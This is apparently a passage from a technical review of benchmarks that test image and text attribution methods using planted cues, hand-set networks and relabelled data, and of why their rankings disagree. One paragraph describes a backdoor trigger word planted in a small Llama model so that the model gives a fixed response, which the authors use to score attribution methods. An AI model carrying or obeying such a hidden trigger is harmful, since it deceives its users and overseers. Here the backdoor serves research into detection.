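A researcher who builds a dataset knows which features predict the label, but not which of them a trained network will use. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard learning theory doesn't guarantee that a model uses every relevant feature, and that a model may ignore redundant features completely. If two features in a benchmark both predict the label, the mask may mark one that the network ignores.

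### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by cutting objects out of COCO photographs and pasting them onto photographs of scenes. It has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images.

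Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog in a bedroom should matter more to the object network than to the scene network. Their model contrast score measures whether an attribution method reflects this:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

G is the average attribution per pixel on the pasted object, averaged over correctly classified images after rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. A method's score is its G for the object network minus its G for the scene network, so values of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.4. An edge detector would score about 0, because it produces the same picture for both networks. Grad-CAM had the highest score of the methods that produce heatmaps.

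This comparison is well founded because every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scenery contains no information about the object label. The object network was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have used the objects. The objects can't help the scene network, but they can still lower its accuracy, which rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when Yang and Kim removed them.

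Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, varying how many of the ten kinds of scene contained dogs in the training data. For the first network, only bamboo forests contained dogs. For the second, two kinds of scene did, and so on up to all ten. Yang and Kim expected the dog to matter most when it appeared only in bamboo forests. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo and ignore the dog, however well the dog predicts the label.

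Yang and Kim's paper, which came first, contains a partial answer. They claim to know only the dog's relative importance, which they checked by removing the dogs. For the network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests, accuracy on those forests fell from 97% to 78%. The network relied on the dog for some images but still recognised most of the forests without it, so a heatmap that mainly highlights the bamboo could be correct for many of them.

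The dog's importance also didn't decline steadily as dogs appeared in more kinds of scene. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in one to six kinds of scene, and by at most two points when they appeared in seven or more. Yang and Kim compared the attributions with these measured drops, which is safer than assuming that importance follows from how often the dog appears. Zhou and colleagues question such removal tests because the network may behave unpredictably on images unlike its training data. That concern is weaker here than for objects on a plain grey background, because a forest without a dog is an ordinary photograph.

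Another of BAM's tests works on any network. Yang and Kim add a dog to an image and adjust the dog's pixels until the network's outputs are almost the same as without it. They expect the attribution in that area to stay within 10% of its original value. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient failed on over 80% of the images. But unchanged outputs don't prove that the network ignores the dog. The dog may cover some evidence for the scene while its adjusted pixels supply an equal amount, and the attribution in that area could then rightly change.

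### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so that the background perfectly predicted the label. They then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was right 97% of the time when they showed it the backgrounds without any animals. They took this to mean that a correct heatmap should highlight the background and not the animal.

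The 97% shows that the background is enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the animal. Three kinds of network could learn from this data:

| What the network uses | Animal on its usual background | Background alone | Animal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background | Correct | Correct | Guesses |
| Only the animal | Correct | Guesses | Correct |
| Either one | Correct | Correct | Correct |

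Adebayo and colleagues' result rules out only the possibility that the network relies on the animal alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found it accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both. A correct heatmap for such a network might well include the animal.

High accuracy on animals shown without a background is good evidence that the network can use the animal, because the unfamiliarity of such images could explain low accuracy but not high accuracy. It doesn't show how much the network uses the animal when the background is also present, so the claimed mask is unproven, though it may be correct. Pasting dogs onto skies would help settle this. If the network classified nearly all of them as birds, the background would clearly dominate.

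A mask that covers everything except the dog also shows what the animal is by its outline. Zhou and colleagues point out that a heatmap matching this mask could come from a network that recognises the dog by that outline.

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, an image-similarity measure, to compare the heatmaps from fifteen attribution methods with two masks. The plain mask assigns all attribution to the background. The weighted mask multiplies the plain one by the heatmap that the same method produces for the background without the animal. Scores against the weighted mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they took this as evidence that the methods detect the background cue.

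But the weighted mask mostly tests whether a method's heatmap for the background stays the same when an animal is added. An edge detector would do well, since the edges in the bamboo don't move. The two masks can also give opposite results. VarGrad scored best of the fifteen methods against the weighted mask (0.98) and second-worst against the plain one (0.075).

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) lists this design among "decoy datasets", in which a researcher adds a misleading cue to the training data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) builds a network modeled on Adebayo and colleagues' work. In one of its examples, Integrated Gradients marks both the object and the background, while a smoothed and squared version marks the blue sky. If the network used both the object and the background, the first heatmap would be correct, even though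 it looks less decisive.

### What a balanced background guarantees

High accuracy is better evidence that a network relies on the object when the background contains no information about the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its networks reach about 99% accuracy, and the paper infers from this that they rely on the shapes. The inference holds if each shape is equally likely to appear on any background. If triangles appeared mostly on beach scenes, 99% accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because a network could use the beach to predict the label.

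Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, made the balance explicit. In one of their image sets, every combination of shape, colour and background appears equally often. In another, certain shapes tend to appear on certain backgrounds. The table shows the share of Integrated Gradients' attribution that fell on the shape:

| Network | Balanced backgrounds | Linked backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
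| Convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Vision transformer | 0.68 | 0.49 |

In the balanced data, the background could not help either network predict the correct answer, yet about a third of the transformer's attribution fell there. The transformer was right only 82% of the time, so it may have been responding to irrelevant parts of the background. Integrated Gradients may also have assigned attribution to the wrong pixels. Balancing the data limits which features can improve accuracy, but an imperfect network can still respond to others.

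### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep natural photographs, in which the original features do predict the label. They therefore weakened the link between those features and the label before adding a new cue. For two species of bird, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability r and switch it to the other species otherwise.
2. Edit the photograph according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark if the new label is positive.
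3. Train a network on the edited photographs and new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on new photographs that have gone through the same process.

A network that ignores the edit can reach an average accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r), where r is the fraction of labels left unchanged. If r is 0.8, a network that recognises every bird is 80% accurate, because a fifth of the labels have been switched. If r is 0.2, it can also reach 80% by giving the opposite answer. If r is 0.5, recognising the bird doesn't help predict the new label. Accuracy reliably above p* therefore shows that the network uses the edit.

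The word "reliably" matters because a finite test set might happen to contain fewer switched labels than expected. For N test images, the chance of at least k correct answers without using the edit is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

With r = 0.8 and 200 test images, a network that ignores the edit would get 160 right on average. It would have a 4.3% chance of getting at least 170 (85%) right and about a 0.01% chance of getting at least 180 (90%) right. So 85% accuracy is weak evidence that the network relies on the edit, while 90% is strong evidence.

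The threshold should be higher if the researcher trains many networks. Out of 100 networks that ignored the edit, about four would get 170 or more right by luck. With a threshold of 179, the chance that any of them would pass is about 2%, assuming each network has an independent test set.

A network that passes the threshold must use the edit, but it may also use other features. Suppose it follows the edit on a share q of the images and the bird on the rest. With r = 0.8, its expected accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2q, so 90% accuracy could mean that it follows the edit on only half of the images. With r = 0.5, its expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5q, so 95% accuracy would require it to follow the edit on 90% of the images.

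The switched images allow a more direct check. With r = 0.8, about 40 of the 200 test images have a bird that indicates one label and an edit that indicates the other. A network that recognises the birds and classifies by them will get nearly all of these wrong, and one that classifies by the edit will get them right. Such images also made up a fifth of the network's training set, so they are not a new kind of input.

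### Why a missing watermark counts

Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network could learn to answer "positive" if there is a watermark at the top and "negative" otherwise. For a negative image, the evidence is then the empty strip at the top, so a correct heatmap would highlight that strip and score 0 against a mask of the watermark at the bottom.

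Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all the areas that any of the possible edits could have changed:

$$\phi_{\cup}(x) = \bigcup_{l} \phi_l(x)$$

Here φ_l(x) is the set of pixels that edit l changes in image x. In the example, the mask includes both strips for every image. If the software places the watermark at a random position within a rectangle, the mask is the whole rectangle.

Scoring against the union avoids penalising a correct heatmap, but lets some wrong ones pass. If the network uses only the top strip, a heatmap that highlights only the bottom strip still gets a perfect score. The larger area also raises the score of a random heatmap. A low score against the union is therefore more informative than a high one.

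### The results for 100 networks

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each on a pair of easily confused bird species. They set r to 0.5 and, for each network, applied one of five edits to the positive images only: blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, or a watermark. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of networks that reached over 95% accuracy.

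They expected nearly all the attribution to fall inside the mask, but no method consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside a mask that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would score 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Its results also depended strongly on the type of edit.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This makes sense for methods that hide parts of the image, such as LIME. They can hide a watermark that is there, but they can't add a missing one to see how the output changes.

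In theory, attribution to the edit should rise during training as a network becomes more accurate and relies more on the edit. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the edits were, and again found a consistent trend only for SHAP with watermarks, where more visible watermarks received more attribution. That is a drawback in practice, because people need the most help with cues that are hard to see.

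In another 120 networks, Zhou and colleagues varied r between 0.5 and 1. They used the Shapley value to calculate the edit's share of the credit in a network with perfect accuracy. Adding the edit first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it after the original features raises accuracy from at most r to 1. Averaging the two gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the edit a share of at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r is 0.8.

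For watermarks, SHAP's attribution declined as r rose, as the calculation suggests. The gradient stayed in the expected range only for images with a watermark. For other edits, no method showed the expected pattern, not even SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The lack of a decline isn't an error in itself, because a network can ignore the birds at any value of r if the edit alone predicts the label perfectly. Attribution below the expected range is better evidence of a problem.

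Zhou and colleagues argue that features outside the mask can't contribute to high accuracy when r is 0.5, but this is too strong for some of the edits. A photograph may have a dark centre because the bird is black, and a network may need to compare the centre with the edges to tell whether someone has darkened it. The edges would then be a suppressor variable. The same could be true of blurring and shifted colours. Some of the attribution outside the mask may therefore be correct, so a perfect score is a fairer standard for watermarks, which a network can recognise by their shape alone.

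### Planted words

The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The networks reached over 97% accuracy, which they could only do by using the articles.

They first tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when the network combines the words of a review. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over eleven training runs. Before applying attention, the network mixes information between neighbouring words, so the position of "beer" may also hold information about the article before it. A low weight on the article therefore doesn't mean that the network ignored it, which is a reason not to read attention weights as attributions.

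Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part of the network selects words and another classifies the review from the selected words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly in most settings. In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review depended on the label, while those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The models then sometimes selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones. The classifier sees only the selected words, but a reader can't tell which of them it used.

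In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and co-authors proposed a protocol and two metrics for testing whether attribution methods reveal such shortcuts in text classifiers. They compared many configurations of the four most popular methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts than ones it had recommended. A method's performance therefore depends partly on its configuration, and developers can use a planted shortcut to choose the settings.

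Lee and colleagues planted a trigger word in a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained it to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contains the word and to answer normally otherwise. They also made a version that responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows the average score for attribution on the trigger word, where 1 is best:

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
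|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but the size of the scores depends heavily on the model. Removing one word at a time is also ideally suited to a prompt with a single trigger. If the prompt contained the trigger twice, the method would fail in the same way that deletion fails on the OR model.

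### Networks with hand-set weights

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a network learned in training by setting its weights by hand. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional network this way in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*. They argue that this is easier than designing a training set that leaves only one way to reach the answer, if such a set is even possible.

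Their network detects small patterns and combines them with logical operations. If x and y are 1 when a pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, the operations are

$$x \text{ AND } y = x + y - 1, \qquad x \text{ OR } y = x + y, \qquad \text{NOT } x = 1 - x$$

The network limits results to the range 0 to 1. One class requires a pattern at two positions, another requires it at exactly one of the two, and another requires it to be absent from four positions. Because Brandt and colleagues know every step of the computation, they can trace the influence of each pixel back from the output.

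Fourteen methods were scored on how well their heatmaps matched the size and sign of the true contributions, with 1 as the best possible score. Integrated Gradients scored 0.94, gradient × input 0.90, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a pattern, including those at positions the later layers ignore.

No method fully explained the class defined by a missing pattern. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always assigns zero attribution to an empty black area. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that darkening pixels suits classes that require a pattern to be present, so part of the method's high score may come from the choice of classes.

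*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, extends the approach to vision transformers. Attribution methods again highlight irrelevant copies of a pattern and fail to show that an absent feature determined the class. Together with Zhou and colleagues' results for missing watermarks, the failure on absent features is good evidence of a general weakness, because the watermark networks were trained and the pattern networks were built by hand.

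Hand-built networks can also reveal software errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' models, some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every class. If the scores change from 2 and 1 to 7 and 6, the probabilities are still 73% and 27%, so these inputs should get no attribution. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this model when Lee and colleagues ran it with Captum, a popular software library. They traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the raw scores, and applying it to the raw scores reduced the error to zero. With a natural photograph, nobody could have told whether the odd result came from the network, the method or the code.

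Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't determine a unique correct attribution. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value distribute the credit differently. Lee and colleagues compute the scores they treat as correct by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, while Brandt and colleagues divide the credit for an OR among its active inputs. A method that follows another convention will lose points but may still describe the network correctly.

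### Whether the results carry over to natural data

A watermark is a single, local cue, whereas a network trained on natural photographs may combine several cues, such as fur, shape and scenery. A network trained with r = 0.5 gains nothing from learning about birds, and its heatmaps may be easier or harder to get right than those of a classifier that needs hundreds of features. Raising r makes the task more like a natural one but makes it less certain what the network uses.

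Yang and Kim present their benchmark as an easier test, and argue that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. This sounds reasonable, but Lee and colleagues' results include counterexamples. They ran the same tests on hand-built networks and on networks trained to do the same tasks. The table shows the average squared error of the attributions, so lower is better:

| Task and method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
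|---|---|---|
| One feature cancels another, Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| One feature cancels another, Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Logical OR, gradient × input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

Integrated Gradients had three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the hand-built network with cancelling features, but about the same error on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few neurons whose gradients become zero, while training spreads it over many. The failure therefore depended on the network's construction rather than on the task. A failure on a hand-built network shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong on networks that people use.

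Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built networks may not hold in the real world, but argue that building a network by hand is the only way to guarantee that it works as expected. They also include trained networks for comparison, and note that the behaviours they test occur in practice. For example, a normal temperature suggests a lower risk of death, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.

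Tests with planted cues are most convincing when the planted cue resembles the one people are worried about. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers "dry run" an attribution method on a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature before they apply it to the real one. A hospital worried about timestamps could reassign the labels of its own X-rays, add timestamps to one class and train the same type of network it plans to use. If the heatmaps don't highlight the timestamps, which the network must be using, the hospital shouldn't rely on the method to find unknown cues. If they do, the hospital has evidence that the method can detect timestamps, but not that it can detect a subtle difference in contrast between two scanners. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative software to plant more realistic features, which would widen the range of cues that such a test can cover.

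### A checklist for dataset designers

1. **List everything that predicts the label.** Include the outlines left by cutting and pasting, shadows, and places where an object could have been but isn't.
2. **Remove the alternatives.** Balance the backgrounds across the labels, or reassign the labels. Use r = 0.5 if the mask is supposed to contain nearly everything the network uses.
3. **Calculate the best accuracy without the planted cue before training.** Then choose a test set large enough to show that a network has exceeded it, and raise the threshold if there are many networks.
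4. **Report accuracy on conflicting images separately.** These are images in which the planted cue points to one label and the original features point to the other. Include some in the training data so that they aren't unfamiliar.
5. **Draw the mask around every place that an edit could have changed.** Use the same rule for images with and without the edit, and report how much of the image the mask covers.
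6. **Check whether the network needs the surroundings to detect the cue.** If it does, don't count all attribution outside the mask as an error.
7. **Include cases in which a feature's absence determines the label.** Score them separately, because a good average can hide failures on them.
8. **Train several networks of more than one type.** If there is a hand-built network, train another on the same task and publish both results.
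9. **Score an edge detector and a uniform heatmap as well.** If either does about as well as the real methods, the benchmark can't show that those methods reflect the network.
10. **State the convention behind the correct scores.** This includes the baseline and how the benchmark divides credit when either of two features is enough.

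## Whether the evaluations agree with one another

An attribution method may find every planted watermark and still score poorly on a deletion test. One of the two tests may be faulty, or they may measure different things.

Even two sound tests can disagree. Suppose a classifier reads the film review "excellent, superb and never dull", and one heatmap gives its highest score to "excellent" while another gives it to "never".

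| Text the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.90 |
| Only "excellent" | 0.80 |
| Everything except "excellent" | 0.85 |
| Only "never" | 0.50 |
| Everything except "never" | 0.50 |

Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank "excellent" and "never" in opposite orders. A sufficiency test keeps only the chosen word, and a smaller fall in probability is better. "Excellent" scores better here, with a fall of 0.10 against 0.40 for "never". A comprehensiveness test deletes the chosen word, and a larger fall is better. "Never" scores better on this test, with a fall of 0.40 against 0.05, because "superb" makes up for the loss of "excellent".

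Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which checks how well the attributions predict changes in the output. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves three choices open: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. These choices have to depend on the explanation's purpose. A doctor may want to know whether a timestamp is enough to produce a diagnosis (sufficiency) or whether the diagnosis would change without it (comprehensiveness).

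Other disagreements can arise because a test is wrong. To check for this, researchers need a network whose correct attributions they already know.

### A network built to count colours

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, designed both the images and the network. To show why designing the images alone isn't enough, they first trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when they separated the objects, it recognised only the ones near the edge. This two-image example shows that a network can ignore a designed feature, but it doesn't show that networks often do.

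In their multi-colour-sum setting, each image has a dark grey background and four patches, each with its own colour. About half the pixels in a patch have that colour and the rest match the background. The task is to name the colour with the most pixels. The network has hand-set weights and works in three steps:

1. It compares every pixel with each known colour. To check whether a colour value x equals N, it computes

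$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, the first expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if x is exactly N. A pixel counts as a match if its red, green and blue values all pass. Convolutional layers then count the matching pixels for each colour. The last layers pass on the totals, and the network converts them into probabilities.

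Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, so its correct attribution is +1. Pixels of the other three colours lower that probability and get −1, and background pixels get 0.

Zhang and colleagues also made the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. If a pixel has a colour the network doesn't recognise, extra channels switch on and disturb the totals through random connections. The deletion and insertion tests trigger this because they fill in pixels with black, which looks almost like the dark grey background but isn't one of the recognised colours.

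They ranked eight attribution methods by F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision here is mass accuracy. Recall is the average attribution of the mask's pixels after rescaling the highest score to 1. A heatmap that gives a mask's four pixels scores of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and nothing to the background, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.325, so its F1 score is 0.49. This penalty for uneven scores is fair here because every pixel of a colour matters equally, but it might not be fair in a natural photograph.

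The table gives the reported rank correlations between the F1 ranking and the rankings from three mask-free tests:

| Test | With unpredictable behaviour | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These figures don't match the ranks listed for the eight methods. For insertion on the unpredictable network, the squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 114, so the correlation should be

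$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 114}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} = -0.36$$

Recalculating from the listed ranks gives −0.19 for deletion and 0.02 for Sensitivity-n. For the network without the unpredictable behaviour, it gives 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43. The two recalculated sets aren't directly comparable, because the F1 score in the second covers all the coloured pixels instead of only the winning ones. Both the reported and recalculated figures show that insertion is a poor guide on the unpredictable network, but only the reported figures support Sensitivity-n as a fairly good one.

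Integrated Gradients came seventh by F1 score but first in insertion and deletion. This may be because Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline, the same colour that both tests use to replace pixels. A method can therefore score well on a test because both rest on the same wrong assumption. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only if the methods share choices such as the baseline.

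### How little eight methods can show

If two tests put six of eight methods in the same places and swap only the first and the last, the correlation is −0.17. A single method can therefore change the result a great deal. The usual approximation gives these 95% confidence intervals for the reported correlations:

| Reported correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.69 to 0.71 |
| 0.47 | −0.35 to 0.88 |
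| 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |

All three intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that the order of the three tests could easily change with other methods. The intervals treat the eight methods as a random sample of all attribution methods. More images would make the ranks of these eight more certain, but only more methods would narrow the intervals. Even with 17 methods, a correlation of 0.47 would have an interval from about −0.01 to 0.78.

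The evaluations agreed much more closely in a second setting, where the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. With eleven methods, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00. But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the mask-free tests to this task. They removed one pixel at a time and counted a success whenever the remainder changed, which happens only for white pixels. The mask consists of the same white pixels, so the adapted tests were in effect counting mask pixels.

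### Sixteen benchmarks and their winners

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues classify their sixteen constructed benchmarks by the choices the designers made:

| Choice | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Relevant element | Simple shape 7, more complex figure 4, real image 5 |
| Position | Random 10, fixed 6 |
| Background | Plain 6, composed from other images or textures 5, none 5 |
| Source of the correct answer | Presence of an element 12, importance set in advance 3, removal of parts 1 |
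| Form of the correct answer | Relevant or not 12, value or sign for each pixel 3, relative importance 1 |
| Usable with one's own images | Yes 5, no 11 |

All five reusable benchmarks are mosaics. One of them, BlockMNIST, is a very simple mosaic that stacks a handwritten digit and a meaningless pattern. A hospital that wants a constructed test on its own scans without designing one is therefore limited to mosaics, which cannot detect errors inside a tile.

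Different attribution methods do best on different benchmarks. For example, LRP did best on CLEVR-XAI's simple questions, Grad-CAM had the best model contrast score in BAM, and SHAP did best on the edited bird photographs of Zhou and colleagues. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on the model and the dataset, and that benchmarks meant to resolve the disagreement between attribution methods now give conflicting results.

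Comparing only the winners exaggerates the disagreement, though, because two benchmarks could rank twenty methods almost identically and still put different ones first. The studies also test different methods. The sixteen studies cover 32 methods, but even the most frequently tested, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, appear in only eleven studies each, and thirteen methods appear in just one. Excitation Backprop came a close second in the only study that tested it, so the review's suggestion that methods which never win may be unreliable is unfair to methods like it.

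### Large comparisons without masks

Running many tests on the same methods avoids the problem of evaluations that each cover different methods. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, did this with 17 methods and 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, and the rest measure stability or simplicity. They used photographs, retinal scans, satellite images and three-dimensional data, and trained or obtained two convolutional networks and a transformer for each dataset.

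The table shows where five of the 17 methods ranked on the two-dimensional images. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 13 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
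| LRP for transformers | 4 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 |

The tests disagree about Grad-CAM++, which does poorly on insertion and deletion but well on IROF and ROAD. Its coarse, blob-like heatmaps may suit IROF, which removes whole segments, and ROAD, which Song and colleagues found to favour smooth heatmaps.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For four methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the metrics passed this test in only about 27% of cases. Failing it doesn't prove that the metrics disagree, because a handful of metrics may be too few to detect modest agreement. The metrics mostly agreed on KernelSHAP, which ranked near the bottom, so agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a method did well.

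They recommend using many metrics and reporting both a method's average rank and how much its ranks vary. On this basis, they suggest Expected Gradients as a first choice. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusual metric, but it does not remove an error that many of the metrics share, such as one caused by a network's reaction to missing pixels. They chose each method's settings by looking at the heatmaps, so the comparison also depends partly on visual judgement.

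Two papers found moderate agreement at best. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations for models that process documents, reports correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between Sensitivity-n and other faithfulness metrics, while infidelity and one further metric correlated with none of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes building a predictor from an explanation and testing it on new data. The resulting rankings of explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from one established metric and 0.43 with those from infidelity. These averages come from 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, so they are much more precise than a correlation from a single ranking, but they describe only the four methods ranked.

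### Why Grad-CAM fails on cubes and leads on X-rays

Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI. In the chest X-ray comparison by Saporta and colleagues, it generally located the marked conditions better than the other six methods, though worse than radiologists. The two comparisons differ in many ways, so there are several possible explanations for the conflicting results.

Resolution and object size matter. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI rose sharply on large objects. Chance can't explain most of the rise, because even a 1,000-pixel object fills only 6% of the image. On the X-rays, Grad-CAM also did worst on conditions that cover a small area.

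**Architecture** is the other likely cause. Many chest X-ray classifiers, such as DenseNet-121, average each feature map over all P positions and then add up the averages with a weight w_k for each map:

$$S = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} A_{k,p}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,p}} = \frac{w_k}{P}$$

Here A_{k,p} is the activation of map k at position p. The gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it in Grad-CAM loses no information. But in CLEVR-XAI's Relation Network, averaging loses information about which object the question selected. Klein and colleagues also found that the ranks of Grad-CAM and its relatives changed more between architectures than those of most other methods.

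**Tuning** explains much less. Even with a poorly chosen black baseline, Integrated Gradients had three times Grad-CAM's mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI.

**The choice of score or mask** can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels. One heatmap gives equal scores to 150 pixels, including the whole lesion, and another gives equal scores to 30 scattered pixels inside it. The broad heatmap has a mass accuracy of 0.67 and the scattered one has 1.00. IoU, which researchers often use for X-rays, reverses the order, with values of 0.67 and 0.30. In *AttributionLab*, Grad-CAM had the lowest F1 score of the eight methods, but it reached the 0.5 needed to pass the test when Zhang and colleagues smoothed the masks to allow for its coarse heatmaps. The original masks put such methods at an unusual disadvantage because only about half the pixels in a patch count as relevant.

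This doesn't explain why Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI, because it also came last there on rank accuracy. The best-supported explanations are size and architecture, but nobody has varied them one at a time in these two comparisons. A useful first step would be to apply every method at the same layer. When Rao and colleagues did this with mosaics, Integrated Gradients matched Grad-CAM. The X-ray result shows only that Grad-CAM matched radiologists' outlines better than the other methods did, not that it was more faithful.

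### Whether rankings carry over to natural images

LATEC provides some evidence that rankings are stable between natural datasets. Klein and colleagues found only small differences between datasets of the same type and between most architectures. The main exceptions were LRP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM's relatives, whose rankings changed between convolutional networks and transformers. Gevaert and colleagues had found a reversal between ImageNet and handwritten digits, but those two datasets differ far more in image size and content than the ones in LATEC do. LATEC has no constructed images, so it can't show whether a ranking on rendered shapes predicts one on photographs.

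*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) adapts the single-deletion test from FunnyBirds to photographs. It divides each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, deletes one at a time and measures the fall in the class score. It then calculates the rank correlation between these falls and the total attribution in each patch. Before the test, it fine-tunes the network on training images, half of which have one random patch missing. Because the choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, the hole can't reveal the class, as it can in ROAR.

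Fine-tuning barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on whole photographs, from 76.1% to 76.9%. On photographs without their most important patch, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so the model's unfamiliarity with such images had probably caused part of the original loss. The ranking of methods was similar with 64 patches instead of 16. But the OR problem remains, because the test deletes only one patch at a time.

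The results of this test conflict with earlier work on at least one point. Hesse and colleagues found that signed scores often did better than absolute values, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found that squaring the scores of the basic methods improved their results in ROAR. Deleting a patch can raise the class score, which only a signed heatmap can predict.

*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) tests attribution methods on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet with the same three architectures (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16). This is close to a test of whether results transfer between the two datasets, but the removed regions are bird parts in FunnyBirds and square patches in ImageNet, and the software fills them in differently. If a method did well on the birds and badly on the photographs, the images, the regions or the fill could be responsible.

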